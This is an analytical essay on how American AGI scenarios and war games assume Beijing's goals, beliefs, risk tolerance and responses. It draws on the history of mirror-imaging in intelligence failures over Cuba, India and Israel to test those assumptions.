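# How American AGI scenarios model Chinese decision-making, and the risk of mirror-imaging

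## What must an AGI scenario assume about Beijing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. An AGI scenario is an imagined account of a future in which such AI arrives, written to test plans rather than to predict. American think tanks, AI companies and forecasters have produced many of these scenarios, usually with China as the rival that has to react to an American lead. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, is one of the main producers. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, say its work on the subject began in December 2023, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts its simulations in the hundreds.

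Anyone who writes China into a scenario has to decide what Beijing wants and how it will behave under pressure. Beijing here means the central leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and the state, not Chinese companies, scientists or local governments. Much of what a writer would need to know about that leadership is secret. Analysts who lack evidence about an adversary easily assume that it reasons as they do, an error called mirror-imaging.

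### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures AI systems against it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Mitre (2025) defined AGI more loosely in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, as human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His definition includes superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that a superintelligence could potentially set its own goals. The choice of definition matters for a scenario because an American superintelligence would be a bigger problem for China's leaders than an American system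 that only matched a well-educated adult.

It is also unclear whether anyone could tell when a company had reached AGI. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd call the threshold "potentially unknowable". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". In a realistic scenario, then, Beijing probably reacts to a claim about AGI, made by a company or by Chinese spies, before it can examine the system.

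Scenario writers can set such doubts aside by assumption. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and reasons from there. In a tabletop exercise, participants also act as officials and choose responses to the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks Washington for support. The players then recommend a course of action to the US president. They all play the American side, so they take China's decision as given.

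A state's first-mover advantage is what it gains by reaching AGI first. Analysts call it decisive if rivals could no longer resist or catch up. Mitre gives the example of a "wonder weapon", a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage as what would drive an all-out race. Whether the advantage would exist is a separate question. Mitre also told the senators that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than the first breakthrough. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a tolerable cost, and could sometimes fail to do so.

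Preventive action is sabotage or force that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while preemptive action answers an attack that the state thinks is imminent. Mitre warns that misperception could set off "preemptive strategies", but if Beijing wrecked an American data centre because its owner might reach AGI next year, it would be acting preventively and risking a great deal on a forecast. Americans are also contemplating preventive action against China. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

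### Five assumptions

Every AGI scenario that includes China depends on five assumptions about Beijing, whether or not the writer states them.

*Goals.* Beijing might want AI for economic growth, military power, standing abroad or the Party's security at home, and a crisis can force it to choose among these. CNAS's *Beyond China's Black Box* (2024), a study of foreign and security policy under Xi Jinping, identifies five main trends, one of which is that regime security has been elevated over other concerns. If that is right, a Chinese leader could have reason to worry about a Chinese AGI as well as an American one.

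An AGI scenario must make assumptions about whether Beijing thinks AGI is possible, whether it thinks AGI is near, and whether it thinks that whoever gets there first wins. A government can believe that AGI is possible and near without believing that the first to reach it wins. Mitre warned in testimony that states' perceptions on these points could matter as much as the technology.

A scenario must assume how large a gap Beijing sees between itself and the United States, even if Beijing is wrong. CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both states pursue it, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about which phase they are in. The trend also matters, because a leadership that thinks it is six months behind has less cause for alarm if it believes it is catching up than if it believes it is falling further behind.

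A scenario must specify which risk Beijing fears most. Acting against the United States risks retaliation, perhaps war. Racing risks an accident with a technology Beijing does not control, and doing neither carries a risk of its own.

*Available responses.* Beijing could respond by spending more, copying, stealing, regulating, negotiating, threatening, sabotaging or attacking. A scenario can go wrong by considering too few of these options. When CNAS imagines China getting AGI first, it advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology. Beijing would have the same option, well short of war, if the United States got AGI first.

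### Who decides in China

Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* gives the central role in high-level policy to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, "most importantly Xi Jinping himself". The Standing Committee has seven members; the full Politburo had 24 when Asia Society counted, before the recent purges. CNAS's 2024 study describes a system that has come to center on Xi personally. He has less need to bargain with interest groups, the loyalists around him may fall into groupthink, and even a brief absence could delay government business. Xi now gives AI his personal attention. He attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing is raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

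The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023, is the top body for science policy under the Politburo. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee, chairs it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) worked out from provincial notices and ministry documents that the commission approves large national research projects and seems to meet about once a quarter. He found almost no public reference linking it to AI, though he thinks it almost certainly plays a part out of public view.

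Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, is the most useful guide to the ministries. They produce almost all of China's AI regulations, with direction and approval from the bodies above them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. For years it focused mainly on what AI systems might publish, but its subordinate bodies have lately taken up cyberattacks and loss of human control. It has close access to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government. The Ministry of Science and Technology houses the science commission's office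 and advises on the long-run direction of research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules. The foreign ministry runs AI diplomacy. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, is involved in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. It used to have seven members, but Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that purges have left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, formerly the military's leading anti-corruption official. The Party promoted Zhang to the Politburo on 29 October 2026, according to *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A scenario in which Beijing considers force has to specify who advises Xi on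 what force could achieve. On paper, Zhang is now the only other member of the commission who can do that.

Chinese companies build the models, and their interests overlap with the state's but are not the same, so a founder's ambitions are poor evidence of what Xi wants. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier drive, when leaders thought of AI as a set of applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and central and local initiatives mobilised ministries, local governments and technology firms together. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies are now rushing to build world-class models while "playing a different game" from American firms fixed on AGI.

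### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see roughly how the system is organised but very little of what happens inside it. Frederick Teiwes, a historian of the Party quoted in The China Project's *Lessons from the black box of Chinese politics* (2023), judged that the dominant Western readings of its elite politics have in almost every period been badly wrong, mixed or impossible to verify. He added that the system is largely opaque even to senior members of the elite. The bodies that handle AI are similarly opaque. The science commission worked for over a year before outsiders learned who ran it, as South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* noted in June 2024. The planning agency's role as coordinator of AI policy has never been made public; Sheehan reports it from his contacts and says he cannot confirm how it works. He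 also observes that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while the powerful ones often have no experience of such talks or don't want them. What foreigners hear in meetings may therefore be unrepresentative.

Outsiders know more about some of the five assumptions than others, though. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary and director of central intelligence, said in a remark quoted by CNAS that American intelligence on China's military capabilities and economy is "pretty good", but that the party leadership is "a very, very hard target". Outsiders can therefore say a fair amount about the responses available to Beijing, and something about its declared goals, because the Party publishes plans in bulk. Beijing's private beliefs about AGI, its estimate of the gap and its tolerance of risk are much harder to learn. Those three would probably take shape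 in the flow of information to senior leaders and in Xi's dealings with his top advisers, both of which CNAS lists among the things it cannot see.

Beijing's behaviour is not enough to establish what its leaders think about AGI either. An essay that ChinaFile published shortly before the 2017 Party Congress describes three men standing behind three plain boxes. Two pick theirs up, and the third takes hold of his but leaves it where it is. He may be weak, his box may be heavy, it may contain a bomb, or he may never have meant to lift it. Similarly, if China launches no visible crash programme for AGI, its leaders may think AGI is a fantasy, believe in it but lack the chips, fear the technology, or be hiding a programme.

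### One report, two Beijings

Mitre asked the senators to imagine a leading AI lab announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Suppose the lab is American and the news reaches Beijing. The table describes two invented versions of Beijing that might receive it, both with the same estimate of the gap.

| Assumption | A Beijing convinced that AGI is decisive | A Beijing that sees an industrial technology |
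|---|---|---|
| Goals | Never to be at America's mercy | Productivity, self-sufficiency, stable Party rule |
| Beliefs about AGI | Near, and the first to have it wins | Useful; what counts is adoption |
| Gap with the United States | About a year | About a year |
| Tolerance of risk | High, because waiting looks fatal | Low, and averse to waste |
| Responses it considers | Crash programme, theft, threats, sabotage | Investment, imitation, standards, network defence |

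The convinced Beijing cannot check the lab's claim in time, so it acts as if the claim were true, reasoning that it would rather waste money on a false claim than lose everything by dismissing a true one. It sees a million expert programmers as the wonder weapon. It takes sensitive networks offline, pools the country's chips in one secret project and orders its spies to steal the model. Then the engineers report that even with the stolen model they would need most of a year to catch up, and someone proposes sabotaging the American data centres. This would be preventive action, since no attack on China is under way, but it is hard to argue against on this Beijing's premises.

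The other Beijing sends the news to the planning agency and the industry ministry, and asks what the system could do in a factory or a bank and how soon a Chinese company could offer something nearly as good for less. A year's lag is unwelcome but familiar from other industries. Beijing still hurries to patch its networks, because a million programmers can break into them whatever it thinks of AGI, and it may put more money into computing power. It does not consider sabotage, which would risk a war over a product that China expects to have soon anyway.

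Some public evidence supports the view that Beijing wants AI mainly for industry. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. The Party and the cabinet called for AI to upgrade traditional industries in guidelines of 9 October 2026, summarised in The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. They also promised to hold officials to account for major losses from blind investment, which would make an official hesitate to propose a speculative $200 billion project. But the same guidelines promise breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, and published guidelines cannot show what Xi believes in private.

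ChatGPT's release is one real, though much milder, case of American AI news reaching Beijing. Sheehan writes that alarm at the gap with the United States led the top leadership to rethink the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them, and apparently to give the planning agency its coordinating role. The industrial Beijing would respond this way, but the case is weak evidence about AGI because ChatGPT didn't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

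American players given a crisis of this kind divided along similar lines. Predd et al. report that in the Two Moonshots runs, participants who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage pressed for a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. These were Americans advising an American president, so the result is not direct evidence about Chinese officials, but it makes it harder to justify a scenario in which Beijing has only one possible reaction.

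A scenario in which Beijing turns to sabotage must assume more than that China's leaders believe AGI will be decisive. It must also assume that they think the gap is too wide to close, that they would rather risk an attack than wait, and that someone in the system is willing to tell Xi the plan will work. Leaders who believed in decisive AGI but were two months behind instead of a year would probably just race. They might harden their networks and ask for talks if they strongly feared war.

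## What is mirror-imaging, and how has it misled analysts?

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that the other side will act as the United States would. American intelligence officers worried about it long before anyone wrote AGI scenarios. Richards Heuer discussed it in articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, later published as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). He told analysts always to question the assumption, and his examples of the error include any sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". He conceded that an analyst with no insight into what a foreign government thinks may have nothing else to go on, but said the analyst should never put much confidence in the result.

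Ken Booth, a British scholar of strategy, made the broader argument in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) that strategists see other countries through their own culture, often without noticing. His idea of ethnocentrism includes projecting one's own frame of reference onto others, but also feeling that one's own group is central and superior. An analyst can therefore overestimate either how similar an adversary is or how different.

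### From a gap to a conviction

Mirror-imaging starts with a gap in the evidence. In 1977 American intelligence agencies saw signs of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, but they did not know what the South African government wanted. Many officials in effect asked themselves what use a bomb would be to them if they were South African. They concluded that South Africa would not want one because it had no enemy it could effectively use it on. This was decent strategic reasoning, so it felt like knowledge about South Africa, but it was not based on any evidence from there. The officials then used it to dismiss the signs of a test site. South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons.

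Heuer, who tells the story, says that those who knew least about South Africa were especially prone to this. But Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote in the book's foreword that experts fall into such traps as often as anyone, and that their confidence can make the damage worse.

Contrary signs don't necessarily correct the analyst either, partly because of how memory works. Heuer points out that people seldom re-evaluate information they have already stored. If an analyst dismisses a report in March because it doesn't fit, a second odd report in June doesn't make him more likely to remember the first. He weighs each report alone against a well-established view, and can explain away ten of them without considering what they mean together.

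Mirror-imaging is easy to blame after any intelligence failure, including the American misreading of China in 1950. Enough documents are public on the failures over Cuba in 1962, Israel in 1973 and India in 1998 to check how much mirror-imaging explains each.

### Cuba, 1962

Soviet military deliveries to Cuba accelerated steeply in the summer of 1962, and American officials needed to know whether Moscow would base nuclear missiles there. Analysts answered on 19 September in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which historians usually cite as SNIE 85-3-62. They thought the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but wrote that deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would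 mean Moscow was willing to run far greater risks than it had so far. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence history.

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, explained how the board he led had reached the estimate. The board had no direct evidence that Moscow had decided to send missiles. The CIA's inspector general later identified eight reports from observers in Cuba that might have pointed to them, but Kent thought that two or three at most should have made the board stop and reconsider, and none arrived before 19 September. So the board reasoned from indirect signs. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and they must have known how outraged Americans were at having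 a communist government in Cuba. The board did not think they would run such a risk, "and in Cuba of all places".

The board inferred Soviet caution from the Soviet record, which was reasonable even though the inference proved wrong. It had no such support for its belief that Moscow understood American anger. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reassessment for the CIA's journal, found no sign that anyone had tested that belief. He describes the Soviet leader the analysts imagined as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion and the pressures on American officials.

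The board correctly identified Khrushchev's main motive. He feared an American invasion of Cuba, according to the history Smith relies on, and calculated that the United States would not act against the missiles once they were operational. But Kent admits that his analysts never went on to argue that Moscow might use long-range missiles to strengthen the deterrent. Any AGI scenario makes five assumptions about Beijing. The analysts were right about the equivalent of the first, Moscow's goals, but misjudged how much risk Moscow would accept and which responses it would consider. A scenario writer could likewise describe Beijing's goals correctly and still forecast the wrong action.

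Kent denied that his board had failed to see the world through Soviet eyes. He wrote that trying to do so was the first rule of the trade, and that critics who recommended it were telling analysts something they already knew. He argued that Khrushchev had blundered by misjudging how Americans would react, which the board had judged correctly, and that the Soviets knew this by 28 October. Kent thought this vindicated the board in a way, since no method can foresee exactly when an adversary is about to make a dramatic mistake.

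Kent has a point, because an analyst who regularly predicted blunders would usually be wrong. He also warned that officials who hear only worst cases will either stop listening or be frightened into a bad policy. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, predicted the missiles on 10 August, but one correct dissenter doesn't prove that a better method was available. In his defence, though, Kent was still judging a Soviet decision by an American view of the risks. If Khrushchev thought he might lose Cuba anyway, a dangerous gamble could look better to him than to an American with nothing comparable at stake. He had to remove the missiles, but he got a conditional American promise not to invade Cuba.

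Kent also wondered, after the event, how Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans, a question he should have asked in September. Perhaps the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the public mood accurately, but Moscow paid little attention because it trusted stolen documents more. Smith concludes that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them. Kent is good evidence for this, because he knew better than his critics did that analysts should try to see a situation through the enemy's eyes.

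### India, 1998

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took power in India in early 1998 after pledging to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. On 13 April the CIA circulated a paper on the new government that hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of nuclear policy was imminent. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) includes the declassified paper. India conducted nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet conceded that his agencies had not predicted the tests.

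Tenet had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why. Jeremiah's full report was still secret when the archive published its collection, but he described his findings to reporters on 2 June 1998. American officials had assumed that the BJP would reconsider its campaign promises once in office, as Western politicians often do. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits to conduct a test. Heuer quotes Jeremiah as calling this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

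After the tests, India's ambassador in Washington, Naresh Chandra, told PBS that critics had mocked India's nuclear option as being on life support, and that its neighbours might have concluded that India was of no military consequence. An ambassador's public justification is weak evidence of why a cabinet acted, but it suggests that India was also concerned about its credibility with Pakistan and China. American officials had considered the decision mostly in terms of trade and sanctions.

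Mirror-imaging explains less of this failure than Jeremiah's phrase suggests. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations for a test, and India pulled back under American pressure. Anyone who expected pressure to work again in 1998 was relying on India's past behavior. India had also learned in 1995 what the satellites could see, and it hid its preparations better in 1998. Few people in the Indian government knew of the plan, and official statements suggested there would be no test. Washington had one analyst regularly assigned to watch for one. American intelligence had also missed India's first test, in 1974, and reviewers at the time blamed the low priority of the target and poor communication between agencies. The National Security Archive finds the explanations for the two failures strikingly similar.

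Officials in Washington discounted the published pledge of India's new rulers, the BJP, because Western politicians often forget their platforms, and they projected that habit onto the party. They could have looked at the BJP's own history instead. Its previous government had lasted only 13 days, and Jeremiah thought this was one reason the party moved so fast when it got a second chance.

### Israel, 1973

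Israeli intelligence made a different kind of mistake about Egypt. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, traced the surprise partly to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

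The Israeli conception had once been a fair description of Egyptian thinking, and Israeli officers had not arrived at it by imagining themselves in Cairo. Until late 1972, the Egyptians themselves assumed they could not fight without certain advanced attack aircraft and long-range missiles, according to a Jerusalem Post report on a book that draws on material from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Then Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's source close to the Egyptian leadership, reported that they were leaning towards war without the weapons. The conception was now out of date, because President Anwar Sadat had settled on a strategy that could succeed politically without a military victory.

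Military intelligence kept it anyway. When Egypt and Syria massed forces of unprecedented size along the front lines, the research department explained them as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The department began to lose confidence on 5 October, but its summary still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low". No other body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no second assessment to compare with it. At about 4:30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence warned that war would start at 18:00, four hours later than it actually did.

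In a warning from the eve of the war, since released by the Israel State Archives, a source reported that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational. That detail might have reassured a believer in the conception. The source also reported that the Egyptians were surprised at how little Israel was doing in response to their preparations. They could not tell whether the Israelis were confident, watching events and ready to destroy an attacking army, or did not understand how serious the situation was.

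### The opposite error

An analyst wary of mirror-imaging can overcorrect and decide that the adversary does not reason in any familiar way. Israel's intelligence officers also made this mistake to some degree. The scholar Ofer Israeli recounts that their profile of Sadat described him as narrow-minded and a mediocre statesman. Officers who saw him that way would have found it hard to believe he could plan a new kind of war.

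Analysts who call an adversary irrational are often mirror-imaging. They judge its behaviour by their own logic and blame the adversary when that logic doesn't fit. Heuer warned that when a foreign country's behaviour looks irrational or contrary to its own interests, the analyst has frequently projected American values onto it.

Predicting an adversary's decisions from his doctrine is no safer than mirror-imaging. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited former communists for it. The recruits soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have taken them seriously. Similarly, in 1948 many Americans played down the split between Stalin and Tito, the communist leader of Yugoslavia, because they had put all communist countries in one category.

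The version applied to China is that an ancient civilisation plans in centuries while Americans plan for the next election. The usual example is Zhou Enlai, China's premier, telling American visitors in 1972 that it was too early to judge the French Revolution. But Chas Freeman, an American diplomat who interpreted on that trip, said in 2011 that Zhou was talking about the French unrest of 1968.

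Chinese leaders may well be patient about some things, but analysts would have to establish that issue by issue, as with any other leaders. The belief in a special Chinese patience is also very hard to disprove, because believers can say that Beijing is biding its time if it starts no crash programme for AGI, and that its long plan has reached the next stage if it does. A writer who assumes that Beijing is irrational or endlessly patient also rules out a bargain before the scenario begins, because Washington can't deter an irrational opponent and would take any offer from an endlessly patient one as a trick.

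### When shared incentives are enough

Analysts can predict some of China's behavior without decades of immersion. Structural theories of international politics hold that states often behave alike because their situations are alike. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who published the best-known version in 1979, argued that because there is no world government to protect them, states have to look after their own security, whatever their ideology, and tend to respond when a rival grows stronger. John Mearsheimer later argued that the same condition pushes great powers to seek as much power as they can get. If they are right, predicting that Beijing will respond somehow to a large American lead in AI is not mirror-imaging, because the prediction is based on the position Beijing would be in, not on how an American would feel about it.

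Kent thought that inferences about an individual leader could be fairly safe too, if the leader was in his right mind, was well informed, understood his country's traditional interests, and had to discuss the matter with advisers rather than decide on a whim. These conditions rule out so many options that an outsider can often guess what the leader will choose, and Kent claimed hundreds of correct estimates on this basis. The conditions are worth checking for Beijing, because Xi's personal dominance casts some doubt on both the information and the advice he gets.

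Shared incentives are a much better guide to whether a state will respond than to how or when. Waltz did not claim to explain particular foreign policy decisions. Heuer gives the example of Saudi Arabia: a theory that economic development and foreign ideas destabilise feudal societies implies that the monarchy will fall, but gives no indication of when. A good theory can also lead people to ignore evidence. Specialists on Iran in the late 1970s believed that a threatened authoritarian ruler would use force, and that popular agitation could not topple one whose army and police supported him. For several months after strong evidence to the contrary had accumulated, many of them still expected the Shah to crack down and survive.

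Two governments can agree on the balance of power and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Heuer cites the American belief in 1941 that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs because it recognised American military superiority. Japan attacked that December. A gap in power doesn't by itself determine whether the weaker state will submit, wait, or strike before the gap grows.

In an AGI scenario, an analyst can therefore make some predictions about Beijing with very little knowledge of China. Almost any government would patch its networks against a powerful American model, but governments in the same position could differ over whether to attempt sabotage.

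### Telling projection from inference

Two questions help separate a projection from an inference. Is there evidence from the adversary's own side, such as what its leaders have said, done or paid for? And would the conclusion change if that evidence did? Heuer suggested something close to the second question when he warned that analysts who can't think of anything that would change their minds may be too entrenched to see conflicting evidence.

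The officials who dismissed the South African test site would have failed the first question because they relied only on their own idea of what a bomb is for. Kent's board would have passed it on Soviet caution but failed it on Moscow's supposed awareness of American anger. The Israelis had excellent evidence about Egypt but failed the second question. Kent's board did reverse itself when the photographs came in, but Kent held that the reports from early October should at most have softened its wording, so the board had required very strong evidence to change its mind.

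The test shows only whether the analyst is reasoning about the adversary at all, not whether the conclusion is true. An adversary can plant evidence, as Egypt did with its exercise, and a projection can be right by luck.

A scenario might have Beijing sabotage American data centres because no great power would let a rival reach AGI first. That structural argument supports a response of some kind, but predicting sabotage requires evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about AGI and what risks they have taken in the past. A writer who is sure that Beijing cares only about factories needs the same evidence. If open alarm in Beijing about AGI would support the sabotage scenario, calm has to count against it, at least a little. A writer who would interpret the calm as concealment has a conclusion that no evidence from China can change, and that probably wasn't based on such evidence.

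## How do American scenarios portray Beijing?

Most American AGI scenarios are meant to help Washington make a decision, and China is not their main subject. They often cover Beijing's actions in a paragraph or two. Even these short passages usually contain most of the five assumptions about Beijing, whether stated or implied.

The best-known texts have different purposes. Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues describe, is a tabletop exercise. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, sketches eight possible worlds after AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, urges the US president to win an AGI competition with China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes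 the Claude models, presents two scenarios for 2028. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, is an analytical report.

Two other texts are forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story that they offered as their best guess about how AGI might arrive.

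In the table, an assumption about Beijing is "argued" if the writers give reasons or evidence for it, "stipulated" if they state it without either, and "implied" if it follows from something else they wrote. "Predicted" marks a forecast.

| Text | Goals | Beliefs about AGI | Gap with the United States | Tolerance of risk | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | AGI within 12 months (stipulated) | Possible and very near (implied) | Up to a year, if both sides' claims are true (implied) | High, at least with money (implied) | Crash programme (stipulated) |
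| Cold War 2 (Pavel and colleagues) | Economic and military strength, influence abroad (stipulated) | Too important to let a rival get ahead (stipulated) | Rough parity (stipulated) | Accepts some risk of war and accidents (implied) | Racing, arming, denying resources to the rival (stipulated) |
| The New '90s (Pavel and colleagues) | None given | None given | More than a year and growing (stipulated) | None given | None that works (stipulated) |
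| SCSP memo | World leadership in AI, including AGI (argued) | Worth national programmes (argued) | Behind on models, ahead on organisation (argued) | None given | State investment and adoption (argued); theft (implied) |
| *Situational Awareness* | To match or beat the United States (predicted) | Not yet convinced, but will be (predicted) | Behind, but able to catch up (argued) | High in a close race (predicted) | Building faster, stealing (argued) |
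| *AI 2027* | Manufacturing first, then AI (predicted) | Sceptical until mid-2026, then convinced (predicted) | About six months in 2026 (predicted) | Considers moving against Taiwan, but hesitates (predicted) | Nationalisation, theft, a treaty (predicted) |
| Anthropic paper | To be the leading AI power, control society and strengthen the military (argued) | AI will shape the military balance (argued) | Several months now; in 2028 either a few months or 12 to 24 (predicted) | Deterred by a large American lead (stipulated) | Smuggling chips, copying models, cyberattacks, fast adoption, cheap exports (argued) |
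| *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS) | Mixed; AGI is rising but is not the main aim (argued) | Unsettled (argued) | Differs by phase (stipulated) | Differs by phase (argued) | Differ by phase (argued) |

### A moonshot for China

Two Moonshots depends on one Chinese decision, to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and the rest of its row follows from that decision. Leaders who order AGI in a year must think it is possible and near, and must be willing to risk heavy losses. SCSP cites an estimate that China has pledged well over $100 billion to its entire semiconductor industry since the mid-2010s. The fictional programme would commit a similar sum, and probably a larger one, to one goal in one year.

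The players could doubt that the programme would work. Predd and colleagues report that the players discussed whether the technical claims behind a 12-month timeline were believable, and debated how China would endanger the United States by getting AGI first. But the Party's decision was a fixed part of the scenario.

Rich Girven, of the RAND team that runs the exercises, writes that China announces the programme in that set-up, but in the published report American intelligence agencies discover it. The difference affects what one can infer about Beijing's motives. If Beijing announces a moonshot, it wants somebody to hear about it, perhaps its own officials and investors, perhaps Washington. Secrecy more likely means it is trying to get ahead before anyone can respond, though the intelligence agencies could also be wrong about the programme.

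The programme looks very American in either version. Nine months before RAND published its report, SCSP had urged the president to launch several AGI "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, one of them led by a general, and complained that Washington had preferred pilot programmes. RAND's exercise gives Beijing roughly the policy that American advisers were recommending to their own government. This doesn't prove that RAND was projecting, since China built its first nuclear weapons through a concentrated state effort and a crash programme would not be alien to its history. But a crash programme is also the first thing a Washington strategist would think of, which is a good reason to want Chinese evidence before treating it as likely.

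SCSP did look for such evidence and named two "national programs with the open ambition to achieve AGI": the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does basic research and trains talent, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. Both institutes exist and aim to build AGI, so SCSP offers more evidence than RAND does. However, a research institute's mission doesn't show that the Politburo has decided to pursue AGI. SCSP also judged the two countries by different standards. It counted the institutes as national programmes but reported that the United States had none, although American companies were openly pursuing AGI with far more private money.

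The rest of SCSP's evidence on Chinese ambition is about AI, not AGI. SCSP cites an English translation of China's 2017 national AI plan, a cabinet document published five years before ChatGPT, for its claim that Xi wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also uses "intelligentization" as another name for AGI. Chinese officials use that word for the use of AI across the economy and the armed forces, and Anthropic uses it in the military sense. Treating the two terms as synonyms would make every Chinese plan for smarter factories count as evidence of a drive for AGI.

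### Two countries with one mind

In Cold War 2, the United States and China both develop AGI as fast as they can while trying to deny each other chips and research, and they end up with roughly equivalent systems. They compete over Taiwan and the South China Sea with growing numbers of autonomous weapons. Pavel and colleagues explain that "neither nation feels it can allow its rival to gain a competitive advantage". They class this as a future that empowers America's adversaries, because the United States loses its clear edge.

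A reader could swap the two countries' names in most of the scenario's sentences without changing much. The same is true of The Corked Bottle, in which an AI disaster leads both countries to sign a treaty limiting AGI, and both then cheat on it. Pavel and colleagues call the two countries' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Theories of great-power rivalry give this symmetry some support. They predict that China would respond somehow to an American lead, but not that it would race as fast as it could. The notes to Cold War 2 cite studies of technological rivalry, a history of American science in the Cold War and work on the dual uses of AI, but no Chinese policy document or statement by a Chinese leader. In a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), panelists at an American meeting on AGI risk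 cautioned against presenting the competition as a "simple or symmetric" race.

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose interviewees who had written on geopolitics, technology and AI, and concede that the scenarios may share these experts' blind spots and technical focus. The scenarios differ mainly in how many actors develop AGI and whom it empowers, not in what China's leaders believe.

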